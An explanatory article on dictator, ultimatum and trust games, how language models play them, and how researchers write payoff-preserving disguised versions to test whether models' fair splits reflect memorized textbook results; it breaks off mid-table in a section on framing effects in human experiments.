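# Disguised versions of fairness games given to language models

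## What are these games, and why disguise them?

The dictator game, the ultimatum game and the trust game are short experiments from behavioral economics in which two people, usually strangers, decide what happens to a small sum of money. Economists use them to measure how much people will give up for the sake of fairness or trust, and have run them hundreds of times since the early 1980s. In the last few years researchers have also given the games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and found that many divide the money equally.

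That finding is hard to interpret because the three games appear in many textbooks and journals, and developers train language models on such text. A model that splits equally may only be repeating a well-known result. Researchers therefore write disguised versions, which keep a game's players, moves and payoffs but change its cover story (the setting, people and objects used to describe the rules). For example, a dictator game usually described with 100 points and "another participant" might become one about a farmer with 100 sacks of grain and a neighbor with an empty barn. The plain version is the usual textbook form, whether or not it names the game.

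### The rules, and what people do

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, 10 dollars. The dictator decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second player, the recipient, and keeps the rest. The recipient has no way to respond, so a purely self-interested dictator gives nothing.

Most people give something. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled many experiments, found that the average gift was about 28% of the sum. *Benevolent Dictators* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses that figure as the human baseline for language models. Few people give the average amount, though. In one experiment discussed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), about 20% of dictators gave nothing, about 20% gave exactly half, and the rest fell in between. In another, roughly 40% gave nothing and roughly 40%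 gave half. Hardly anyone gave more than half.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 10 dollars, and the responder can accept or reject the offer. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of 2 dollars, for example, costs the responder 2 dollars and the proposer 8. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, because even a cent is better than nothing. A self-interested proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible. Economists call this reasoning, from the last move back to the first, backward induction, and they call the resulting pair of strategies the equilibrium of the game.

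People depart from this equilibrium in both roles. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Study averages for the share offered ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan. The size of the sum had little effect on offers. The share fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes, measured against national income per head.

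Two details of that meta-analysis matter for comparisons with language models. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept when experimenters asked them in advance for the lowest offer they would take, their acceptance threshold, instead of showing them an offer. They also excluded every experiment without real money at stake, which would have ruled out all games played by language models, since a model keeps none of its winnings.

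In the trust game, the first player risks money by trusting the second. In the standard design, as Johnson and Mislin describe it in *Cultures of Kindness*, the sender and receiver start with 10 dollars each. The sender passes on any part of the 10 dollars, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver then returns any amount, including nothing. If the sender passes on 5 dollars, the receiver gets 15. If the receiver then returns 6, the sender ends with 11 dollars and the receiver with 19. A self-interested receiver returns nothing. A self-interested sender expects this and sends nothing, so both stay at 10 dollars, although sending all 10 would have raised their combined total from 20 dollars to 40.

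*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) later pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders passed on half of their money, and receivers returned 37% of the amount available to them after the experimenter had multiplied it. In the original 1995 experiment, receivers returned about 90% of what senders had invested, according to *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, which is only 30% of the tripled sum. With tripling, a sender breaks even when the receiver returns one third, so senders gain a little at the pooled average (5.55 dollars back for every 5 sent) and lost a little in 1995. In more recent data from six rich countries, reported in *The determinants of trust*, senders passed on 60% and receivers returned 34%.

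### A formula for fair choices

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple way to write down what such people might care about. They call it inequity aversion, and in places inequality aversion. It means a willingness to give up some payoff in order to narrow the gap between oneself and another, whichever of the two is ahead. For two players, the utility of player 1 (a number that ranks outcomes from worse to better) is

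U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two payoffs. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The parameter α is the weight on being behind, and β is the weight on being ahead. A purely self-interested player has α = β = 0. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, so that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 1 would throw away a dollar merely to reduce a lead, which they find very implausible.

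The dictator game shows what β does. Set the total sum to 1 and let the dictator give away a share s of at most one half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so that

U₁ = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each extra unit given, up to an equal split, changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1. A dictator with β above one half therefore gives until the shares are equal, and one with β below one half gives nothing. At exactly one half, the dictator is indifferent among all gifts up to an equal split. The threshold is one half because giving one dollar narrows the gap by two, so each dollar of narrowing must be worth more than fifty cents to the dictator. With 10 dollars and β = 0.6, keeping everything yields a utility of 10 − 6 = 4 and an equal split yields 5. With β = 0.4, keeping everything yields 6, and an equal split still yields 5. No dictator gives more than half,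 because that would reduce their own money and leave them with less than the recipient.

An equal split thus shows only that β is above one half, since a player with β = 0.51 and a player with β = 0.95 make the same choice. The formula also predicts that players give either nothing or half, except when β is exactly one half. Fehr and Schmidt concede that human data contradict this. Their remedy is to replace the constant dislike per dollar of lead with one that increases as the lead grows, which makes gifts in between possible.

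In an ultimatum game, α determines which offers below one half the responder accepts. Accepting a share s below one half yields s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting it yields zero, so the acceptance threshold is α/(1 + 2α). For a responder with α = 1, the threshold is one third. Out of 10 dollars, this responder rejects an offer of 3, which is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and accepts an offer of 4, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2. The threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it.

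A generous ultimatum offer is weaker evidence of fairness than a generous gift in the dictator game, because the proposer may just fear rejection. Given the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assume, even a selfish proposer should offer about a third. The receiver's move in the trust game is closer to the dictator's, and *Aging and wisdom* describes the trust game as a variant of the dictator game for this reason. But the amount the receiver must return to make the players equal depends on whether the receiver starts with money. If both players start with 10 dollars and the sender passes on 5, which is tripled to 15, the receiver has to return 10. Many experimenters give the receiver no starting money, and then returning 5 is enough. Anyone who rewrites the story has to keep track of such details.

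### How language models play the plain versions

Einwiller and colleagues gave the dictator game to eight models from eight companies, using ten neutral wordings of the task and repeating each ten times. Most of the models typically chose an equal split, giving well above the human average. When models didn't split equally, they mostly gave away more than half, which human dictators almost never do. Qwen, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the exception and kept more for itself more often.

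Models that reason at length before answering tend to share less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, all from 2024 and early 2025. The prompt described the game plainly without naming it. The model starts with 100 points, its partner starts with none, and the model decides how many to give. Each model answered 100 times.

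| Developer | Ordinary model | Average share given | Reasoning counterpart | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 49.6% | o1 | 42.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1% |

The share falls in all four pairs. However, the two members of a pair can differ in more than reasoning, except in Anthropic's pair, which is one model with reasoning switched on or off. Another experiment by Li and Shirado avoids this problem by using only GPT-4o. They made it write out a chain of reasoning steps before choosing in a public goods game, where each of four players either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool that the experimenter doubles and divides among all four. GPT-4o contributed in 96%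 of trials without the steps and in 33% with fifteen steps. In one of the shorter chains it wrote, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt hadn't asked for that.

The averages in the table don't show how differently the models played. GPT-4o split equally in 99 of its 100 games. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16, and its average and spread are exactly those of a player who gives half in the other 84. DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to 28 points nearly every time, with a standard deviation of about 4. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern similar to o1's across 12 classic experiments on human behavior, with the models' answers clustering at two extremes and human answers forming a single peak. The contrast is weaker in the dictator game, because people's answers also cluster at nothing and at half.

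As responders, the models accept low offers. Li and Shirado asked each one for its minimum acceptable offer out of 100 points. The average was 10 for GPT-4o and about 7 for o1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reasoning did not change the threshold in the same direction for every model family. DeepSeek's rose from 10 points to about 22, and Claude's also rose. So the claim that reasoning makes models more selfish holds for giving in these experiments, but not for rejecting low offers.

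Under the formula, GPT-4o's threshold of 10% corresponds to an α of 0.125, while its equal split in the dictator game requires a β above 0.5. Being ahead would then weigh at least four times as much as being behind, which is the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume about people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same reversal for Gemma, an open model from Google, which accepted any positive offer in the ultimatum game but had an estimated β of about 0.54. Either these models have a kind of inequality aversion rarely seen in humans, or their choices in the two roles do not come from a single set of preferences.

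### Three explanations for an equal split

When GPT-4o gives away 50 of 100 points, at least three accounts fit.

The first is a memorized result. The description resembles a game that appears many times in the training text, and the model repeats what textbooks or experiments report about it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) counts this among the main doubts about using models as stand-ins for human participants. Li and Shirado had the same worry about the repeated version of their public goods game, so they did not tell the models that the game would repeat or for how many rounds. This was meant to make the literature on repeated cooperation less useful to the models. Their one-shot games have no such protection.

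The second account is that the model has learned a norm, a general social rule such as "share equally with a stranger", and applies it where the situation seems to call for it, whether or not it recognizes an experiment. People do hold such a norm, so a model could learn it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how appropriate various gifts are in a dictator game. The estimated rating rose from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving 5, then fell for 6 and 7. Developers may have strengthened the habit. Li and Shirado suggest, but did not test, that training on human feedback favors cooperative answers.

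The third account is that the model has an outcome preference, meaning that its choices depend on who ends up with what, however the situation is described. The Fehr–Schmidt formula is an account of this type because its only inputs are the two payoffs. "Preference" here means a regularity in choices and doesn't imply feelings. A model with such a preference should divide sacks of grain the same way it divides points, as long as the sacks are worth the same to both parties.

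These accounts can overlap, and different accounts may fit different models. They are hard to tell apart using the plain version of a game, because a model that recalls the literature could reproduce either of two results. Textbooks give both the self-interested equilibrium, in which the dictator gives nothing and the responder accepts anything, and the fair behavior seen in laboratory experiments. Fehr and Schmidt argue that a selfish proposer offers zero, and about a page later they present evidence that most people offer between 40 and 50%.

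Selfish play therefore doesn't prove that a model is working from the payoffs. The reasoning models may give less because they calculate, as Li and Shirado's title suggests, or because they search longer through memory and end at the equilibrium. The model o1 seems to give both textbook answers, half in most games and nothing in the rest. DeepSeek-R1 consistently gives 28 points, which matches the average in Engel's meta-analysis. That may be a coincidence, but a model repeating the human average would also give the same amount each time, while gifts from a group of real people would vary.

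A disguise is meant to keep the model from recognizing the game and recalling a memorized result. Researchers have tried several disguises, including new cover stories for the equal split in a Federal Reserve study and unusual amounts and roles in work by Araujo and Uhlig. If the model still splits equally in a story it does not connect with any experiment, memorization becomes a less likely explanation. A change in its choices is harder to interpret, because the new story may have removed a cue to follow a sharing norm as well as the cue to recall the textbook result. For example, a farmer whose neighbor has an empty barn has a reason to share that a trader dividing a commission with a rival lacks, even when the payoffs are the same.

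## When do two stories describe the same game?

A farmer with 100 sacks of grain and a participant with 100 points play the same dictator game only if everything that matters in one situation has a counterpart in the other. Game theorists call such games isomorphic. Anyone who writes a disguise has to check this before comparing a model's choices in the two versions. If the new story accidentally changes the game, a model that stops splitting equally may be responding to different incentives rather than to the story.

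### Matching two games piece by piece

The definition is simplest for games in which everyone chooses at once. Each player i has a list of strategies, and uᵢ(s) is that player's payoff when the players choose the combination of strategies s. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) contains a compact version of the definition. Pair every player i in the first game with one player j in the second, and every strategy of i with one strategy of j, so that none remains unpaired. Each combination s in the first game then corresponds to a combination t in the second. The games are isomorphic if some pairing of this kind gives

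vⱼ(t) = uᵢ(s)

for all matching players and combinations, where v stands for the payoffs in the second game. Ham (2011), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, credits this idea to the mathematician John Nash and calls it strict isomorphism. According to *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013), two such games "differ only by the player and strategy labels". A good cover story changes nothing else.

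The ultimatum and trust games need a longer definition because their players move in order. Economists draw such a game as a tree that branches at every decision. Casajus (2001), in *Weak Isomorphisms of Extensive Games*, wrote that the field had no established definition for these games, mainly because they are more complex and people interpret them in different ways. A strict one did exist by then, in Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg's *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* (2000). In everyday words, it has five conditions:

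1. Each player in one game has exactly one counterpart in the other.
2. Each point at which someone must choose has a counterpart, which belongs to the matching player and offers matching moves. Chance events, such as a coin toss, keep their probabilities.
3. The points follow one another in the same order.
4. Players know the same things when they choose. If a responder cannot tell an offer of 2 from an offer of 5, the counterpart cannot tell the matching offers apart either.
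5. Wherever the game ends, matching players receive the same payoffs.

The order in which players choose and what they know when they choose are easy to overlook. Sudhölter and colleagues give the example of two people who want to spend an evening together, one of whom prefers a concert and the other a soccer game. If they go to the same event, the person who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get nothing. When they choose at the same moment, neither has an advantage. If both know that the concert lover chooses first, Sudhölter and colleagues expect them to meet at the concert more often, even though the second person cannot see the first person's choice. They cite experiments by Rapoport in support.

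The ultimatum game has a similar problem. In the usual form, the responder sees an offer and accepts or rejects it. In the other common form, the responder sets an acceptance threshold before seeing any offer. The payoffs are the same, but the responder knows less when choosing, so the two forms are not isomorphic. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people respond differently to them. Li and Shirado used the threshold form, so a disguised version of their game would have to use it too. Otherwise, a change in the answers might come from the format rather than the story.

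### Why fairness needs a common scale

Most game theorists accept a looser standard than identical payoffs. Ham describes two alternatives. Cardinal isomorphism lets one multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant, both of which can differ between players. Ordinal isomorphism allows any change to the payoffs that preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes. Gabarró Vallès, García and Serna Iglesias, in *The Complexity of game isomorphism*, similarly distinguish strong isomorphisms, which preserve payoffs, from weak ones, which preserve only preferences. Streufert (2026), in *The Category Gm for Extensive-Form Games*, also requires only matching rankings for games with ordered moves.

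The looser definitions suit their purpose of finding games that call for the same strategy. Ham proves that rescaling each player's payoffs separately leaves every player's best replies unchanged. This rescaling also preserves every Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The computer scientists Tewolde and Conitzer call this a widely used fact.

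But fairness depends on comparing one player's payoff with another's, and separate rescaling destroys that comparison. Suppose a dictator divides 10 units, each worth 1 dollar to the dictator and k dollars to the recipient. A gift of s units leaves the dictator with 10 − s dollars and the recipient with ks. A selfish dictator gives nothing, whatever k is. The two end up with equal money when 10 − s = ks, so the equalizing gift is

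s = 10 / (1 + k)

With k = 1 the gift is 5 units, and with k = 3 it is 2.5. The Fehr–Schmidt formula also predicts that different people will give. Up to the point of equality, the dictator's utility is

U = (10 − s) − β[10 − (1 + k)s]

and each extra unit given changes it by (1 + k)β − 1. The dictator therefore gives if β is above 1/(1 + k), which is one half when k = 1 and one quarter when k = 3. A dictator with β = 0.4 keeps everything in the plain version and gives away 2.5 units in the rescaled one. By the cardinal definition these are the same game.

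Adding a constant to one player's payoff causes the same problem. If the recipient starts with 4 dollars and k = 1, a gift of 3 units leaves both players with 7 dollars.

Experiments with people confirm that rescaling the players' payoffs separately matters. *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) tested several of Nash's assumptions about bargaining on thirty pairs of people. The results fitted his assumption of symmetry, but participants "constantly violated" his assumption that rescaling a player's payoffs makes no difference. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare their payoffs with each other's whenever they can. In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (Kagel, Kim and Moser, 1996), people bargained over chips worth different amounts of money to the two players. Offers and rejections varied with each player's share of the money,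 although proposers tended to adopt whichever idea of fairness favored them. What the players knew about the scale also mattered, since responders were more likely to reject an unequal split of the money when the proposer had made it knowingly than when it was clearly unintentional.

In fairness games, any rescaling has to treat both players alike. Multiplying both players' payoffs by the same positive number a and adding the same constant b to both changes the Fehr–Schmidt utility U to aU + b, which leaves every choice the same. Multiplying is safer than adding because it also preserves each player's share of the total. If each player receives 10 more, payoffs of 8 and 2 become 18 and 12. The gap is still 6, but the richer player's share falls from 80% to 60%, so someone who judges fairness by shares would see a different outcome.

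Paying people in dollars gives experimenters a common scale of value with almost no extra work. With a language model, only the wording of the prompt can set that scale. If the story of the farmer and the neighbor leaves out what a sack is worth to each of them, a model may reasonably treat the neighbor with the empty barn as needing it more.

### Ten hours on a telescope

Take an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, in which the proposer offers a whole number of dollars and the responder sees the offer before answering. A disguised version could read like this:

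> An observatory has ten spare hours on its telescope next Tuesday night. Your laboratory drafts a schedule that gives the Marlow laboratory a whole number of hours, from zero to ten, and your laboratory the rest. The Marlow laboratory reads the draft and either signs or refuses it. If it signs, both laboratories observe as scheduled. If it refuses, the telescope stays closed that night. Each hour is worth the same to either laboratory, and nobody can sell hours or save them for later. The laboratories have never worked together and will not deal with each other again. Both know all of this.

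The drafting laboratory takes the place of the proposer, and Marlow that of the responder. Eleven possible drafts match eleven possible offers, and signing or refusing matches accepting or rejecting. The drafting laboratory moves first in both versions, and Marlow sees the draft before it answers. The outcomes match as well:

| Offer to the second player | Plain version, if accepted (proposer, responder) | Telescope version, if signed (your laboratory, Marlow) | Plain version, if rejected | Telescope version, if refused |
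|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10, $0 | 10 hours, 0 hours | $0, $0 | 0 hours, 0 hours |
| 2 | $8, $2 | 8 hours, 2 hours | $0, $0 | 0 hours, 0 hours |
| 5 | $5, $5 | 5 hours, 5 hours | $0, $0 | 0 hours, 0 hours |
| 8 | $2, $8 | 2 hours, 8 hours | $0, $0 | 0 hours, 0 hours |
| 10 | $0, $10 | 0 hours, 10 hours | $0, $0 | 0 hours, 0 hours |
| Any x from 0 to 10 | $(10 − x), $x | 10 − x hours, x hours | $0, $0 | 0 hours, 0 hours |

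Small edits to a story can make it describe a different game. Suppose Marlow has a better detector and collects three times as much data per hour. The selfish strategies are the same as before, but five hours each now gives Marlow 15 units of data and the other laboratory 5. To equalize the data, a draft would have to give Marlow two and a half hours, which the whole-hour rule forbids. The better detector also changes which offers Marlow rejects. With equal detectors, a responder with α = 1 refuses 3 hours, as it refuses 3 dollars in the plain version. With the better detector, it accepts 2 hours, which yield 6 units of data against the other laboratory's 8 and a utility of 6 − 2 = 4. A researcher who counted hours and overlooked the detector would conclude that this responder had become more tolerant of unfairness.

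Suppose Marlow's project needs at least four hours to produce anything. An offer of three hours is then worthless to Marlow, so even a selfish laboratory might refuse it.

Closing the telescope after a refusal also helps keep the game the same. If the hours went to a school instead, Marlow could reject a draft out of generosity to the pupils, a motive absent from the plain version.

### Four kinds of change

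Researchers who vary these games change different things, and only some of the changes preserve the game.

| Change | Example | Isomorphic to the plain version? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering the same words | Setting out the rules as bullet points, or listing "reject" before "accept" | Yes |
| Replacing the story | Telescope hours instead of dollars | Yes, if all five conditions hold |
| Reassigning roles or amounts | Asking the model to answer as the responder, or dividing 1,000 units instead of 10 | Yes for roles. New amounts break the strict definition but can keep a common scale |
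| Altering payoffs | Giving the responder 4 units after a rejection | No |

Bin Tareaf likewise separates re-rendering from changes to the content, and tests versions that range from a new story to altered payoffs. Separating re-rendering from a new story is useful because re-rendering gives the model no new information. If listing two options in the opposite order shifts a model's choices, a similar shift under a new story may not be caused by the story.

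Switching the model's role between versions doesn't change the game, but it does change the decision the model makes. If a model proposes in the plain version and responds in the telescope version, we can infer little from its offer about the lowest offer it would accept. A fair comparison uses its answers from the same role in both versions.

Changing the amounts takes more care. Replacing 10 dollars with 1,000 multiplies every payoff by 100, so both players stay on a common scale and the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts the same shares. But the number of moves also has to match. Eleven offers in steps of 100 correspond one to one with the original eleven, but if the proposer may offer any whole number, there are 1,001 offers and they no longer do. A total of 7 indivisible units is a bigger change because it rules out an equal split. The closest outcomes are 4 and 3 or 3 and 4, so the proposer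 also has to consider which player should get the extra unit.

A researcher who changes the payoffs deliberately makes a game that is not isomorphic to the original. A selfish responder who gets 4 units for rejecting an offer should reject an offer of 3, but would accept it in the plain version. This tests whether the model responds to the new incentive, not whether its choice stays the same when only the story changes.

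### What a story changes while the payoffs stay the same

A story can meet all five conditions and still differ a great deal from the original, because the conditions cover only players, moves, order, knowledge and payoffs. For example, the writer can change who has a claim to the goods without changing the outcome table. In the plain dictator game, the money comes from the experimenter, and the dictator has done nothing to deserve it. Keeping most of the ten telescope hours looks less greedy if the drafting laboratory won them in a competition or paid for the telescope, and worse if the observatory offered them to both laboratories together.

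The story also determines how close the parties are. Two laboratories at the same university, or two led by old friends, may have reasons to share that strangers lack, while laboratories competing for the same discovery have reasons not to. A writer can state that the parties will have no future dealings, as in the telescope story, but that does not remove loyalty or rivalry from the past.

Professional norms are harder to control because they come with the setting. Astronomers may expect observing time to go to the strongest proposal. In one disguise that researchers have used, the player is a currency trader, who has a duty to make money for an employer.

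Whether two stories describe the same game also depends on the goods being divided. Dollars divide easily, but telescope hours divide less neatly because a real observatory loses time whenever it switches instruments. A model that has learned this may treat an equal split as wasteful even though the prompt mentions no waste. A single painting can't be split, so the game has different moves unless the story supplies a substitute, such as shares in the sale price.

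In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) print a dictator game that combines several of these cues. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote it, and they chose it as an especially good fit to the intended structure. Charles, who is wealthy, wants to help Jeremy, a childhood friend who has run into financial trouble. Friendship, need and a stated wish to help all point toward giving. A model that recommends a generous gift could just be continuing the story, so its answer would be weak evidence of how it treats a stranger in an anonymous experiment.

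### How often writers get the structure wrong

Chan and colleagues wanted many varied scenarios, each based on a known game, so they had both paid online workers and text-davinci-002 write them. The games were the dictator and ultimatum games, a punishment game and the prisoner's dilemma. To control the structure, they broke each game into properties and asked for a separate piece of text on each property. For example, in the dictator game, a writer had to make clear that the recipient must or will accept, and supply three possible divisions, one clearly favoring the recipient, one equal, and one clearly favoring the proposer.

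The model wrote 400 scenarios in total for the dictator and ultimatum games. Three contractors checked each scenario against a list of yes-or-no questions, and Chan and colleagues rejected it if at least two of the three judged that it failed. They rejected 285 of the 400, or 71%. That figure doesn't count failures in the model's descriptions of whether the players would meet again, which were so poor that Chan and colleagues discarded them all and wrote their own.

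The most common errors were in the game, not the prose. In 48% of the scenarios, the proposer had no authority to split the item, for example because it belonged to someone else. In 44%, no offer favored the proposer, which removes the temptation that makes a fair offer interesting. Another fault, found in 40%, was that the scenario did not involve splitting anything. A scenario could have more than one of these faults.

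People also found the task hard. In an earlier batch, where five workers judged each scenario, the workers rejected 64% of those written by people and about 80% of those written by text-davinci-002. Current models are far stronger and probably make fewer such mistakes, but the human failure rate is a reason to check disguises carefully, whoever writes them.

The checking was also unreliable. When Chan and colleagues answered the same questions for 20 dictator and ultimatum scenarios, they disagreed with the contractors' majority on 28% of them. If that rate applies to the 115 accepted scenarios, about 32 are flawed. A second estimate, based on a different author's judgment of only 15 accepted dictator scenarios, was 7%, or about 8 of the 115. Both samples are too small to establish the rate, but even a few flawed scenarios can mislead if one model is more sensitive to the flaws than another.

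The ultimatum scenarios also differ from the standard game. When the receiver rejects an offer, the receiver gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their own share. Chan and colleagues chose this rule because they found it extremely difficult to invent convincing reasons for the proposer's share to disappear too. Economists call this variant the impunity game.

The change removes the usual reason for rejecting a low offer. Take an offer of 2 out of 10 and a responder with α = 1. Accepting yields 2 − 6 = −4 in both games. In the standard game, rejecting yields 0, so the responder rejects. In the impunity game, rejecting leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer with 8, for a utility of −8, so the responder accepts. The same holds for every positive offer x up to an equal split. Accepting is better than rejecting by

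[x − α(10 − 2x)] − [−α(10 − x)] = (1 + α)x

which is positive for any α. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, dislike of being behind can never justify a rejection in this game, because rejecting only widens the gap.

Yet larger versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions recommended rejecting stingy offers more often than smaller ones did. They also recommended more equal splits in the dictator game. Inequality aversion might explain such rejections in the standard game but not in the impunity game, where a learned norm about refusing insulting offers fits better. Chan and colleagues attribute these rejections to a sense of injured reputation.

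## Do people's fair choices survive a change of story?

People often divide the same sum differently when an experimenter rewords the instructions, even if the rules stay the same, and probably few of them know the research on these games. Since human behavior is the benchmark for language models, a model that stops splitting equally under a new cover story was not necessarily reciting what it had learned about the original game.

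Even renaming a single option can change people's choices. *Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2021) describes an ultimatum experiment by Eriksson and colleagues in which people rejected low offers less often when the instructions called rejection "payoff reduction" rather than "costly punishment", although both names are accurate.

### Sellers, quiz winners and a shared pool

In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991, journal version 1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues changed two features of the ultimatum game. The first was the story. In the plain version, the instructions described 10 dollars as "provisionally allocated" to each pair, and one person proposed a division. In the other version, a seller chose a price and a buyer decided whether to buy. Setting a price of 8 dollars was equivalent to offering 2, because the seller earned 8 and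 the buyer 2 if the buyer agreed, and both earned nothing otherwise.

The second change was how people got their roles. Some got them by what looked like chance. Others took a ten-question quiz on current events, and the six of twelve with the best scores moved first. The instructions told these six that they had "earned the right" to do so.

More than 85% of first movers offered at least 4 dollars when the story was plain and roles were unearned, compared with fewer than 45% of sellers who had won the quiz. The buyer–seller story and the quiz each lowered offers on their own too. When Hoffman and colleagues added the quiz to the buyer–seller version, offers fell a little further, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). They attribute much of the combined drop to the buyer–seller story.

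The effect of the quiz may not be real. In three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, Demiral and Möllerström (2020) could not reproduce an effect of earned roles (*The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game*). Their results are not evidence against an effect of the buyer–seller wording.

Other stories make people more generous. Larrick and Blount (1997), in *The claiming effect*, found that players were more generous in social dilemmas than in ultimatum games. A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by taking more, but everyone loses if all of them do. An ultimatum game can be retold as one. Suppose two people take turns claiming money from a pool of 10 dollars, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 10. If the first claims 8, the second can claim 2, which amounts to accepting an offer of 2, or claim more, which amounts to rejecting it. The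 match is not exact, because the second person can reject in several ways and can also claim less than what is left, but these extra moves give neither person a reason to play differently.

### Changed beliefs or a changed norm

A seller may offer less than a proposer for two different reasons. One is that the story changes the seller's beliefs about the buyer. Hoffman and colleagues write the choice of a proposer who cares only about money as picking the offer X that maximizes

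u(M − X) · F(X)

where M is the sum to divide, u is the value the proposer places on the money kept, and F(X) is the proposer's estimate of the probability that the other player accepts. Take M = 10 and let u simply be the number of dollars. Suppose a proposer thinks that half of all responders would accept 2 dollars and that all would accept 5. Offering 2 earns 0.5 × 8 = 4 dollars on average, and offering 5 earns 5, so the proposer splits equally. If the same person, now a seller, thinks that 80% of buyers would accept a price of 8, that price earns 0.8 × 8 = 6.40 dollars and beats the equal split. The offer drops from 5 to 2 although the player is exactly as selfish as before.

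The other reason is that a different norm applies. Strangers who receive money from an experimenter may feel they ought to share it, while few people think a shop owes its customers half the profit. On this reading, the seller asks a high price because that seems proper, even if the buyer is no more likely to accept it.

The best-known evidence for changed beliefs comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In 2004 Liberman, Samuels and Ross gave people the same dilemma, called either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. According to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), 48 people played seven rounds, and cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name. *Spontaneous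 associations and label framing have similar effects* notes that the name also seems to have changed whether players expected the other person to cooperate. Many people cooperate if they think others will, so a name can raise cooperation without making anyone more generous.

Ellingsen and colleagues tested this explanation in 2012 with 448 people and a single round. Cooperation was 18.5 points higher when the game had the Community name than when its name referred to the stock market. The difference disappeared when the players moved in turn, so that the second player saw the first player's move and didn't have to guess it. It also disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own move. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name affects what people believe about each other, not what they want.

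The effect of these names is less reliable than its fame suggests. Of the eleven experiments that *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* lists, three found less cooperation under the Community name, although two of those differences were tiny or not significant. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions under the Wall Street name in a repeated game where one player moves first, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs. The version published later, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024), found the lowest contributions in groups that combined the Community name with the label "First Mover", mainly because the first movers gave less. If names work by changing what players expect others to do, the same name could plausibly create different expectations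 in different groups.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also describes a new experiment, in which 188 people in Zurich played a public goods game in groups of four, each with 20 points to keep or contribute. In a single round, average contributions were between 10.5 and 11.9 points whatever the game was called, with no significant differences. Over ten further rounds, players contributed an average of 11.2 points under the Community name and 7.4 under the Wall Street name. They expected the others to contribute an average of 11.9 and 9.0 points, respectively. But these players saw the results of every round, so their low expectations may have been an effect of low contributions as well as a cause. A language model that answers one prompt is like the single-round players, for whom the name made no measurable difference.

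### Giving chips or taking them

Changed beliefs poorly explain the results of a set of ultimatum experiments in which the story changed only who seemed to own the money. Leliveld (2009), in *Ethics in economic decision-making*, reports three of them, from a 2008 article with van Dijk and van Beest. Students at Leiden University, all acting as proposers, divided 100 chips. A picture showed the chips on a table, on the proposer's side in the giving version, in the middle in the splitting version and on the responder's side in the taking version. Taking 40 chips from the responder has the same result as giving 60, so the three versions have identical payoffs.

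| Experiment | Participants | Value of a chip | Average left to the responder: giving | Splitting | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | Twice as much to the proposer | 49.0 | 59.6 | 64.1 |
| 2 | 111 | Twice as much to the proposer | 50.7 | 53.8 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 119 | The same to both | 35.8 | 34.6 | 50.2 |

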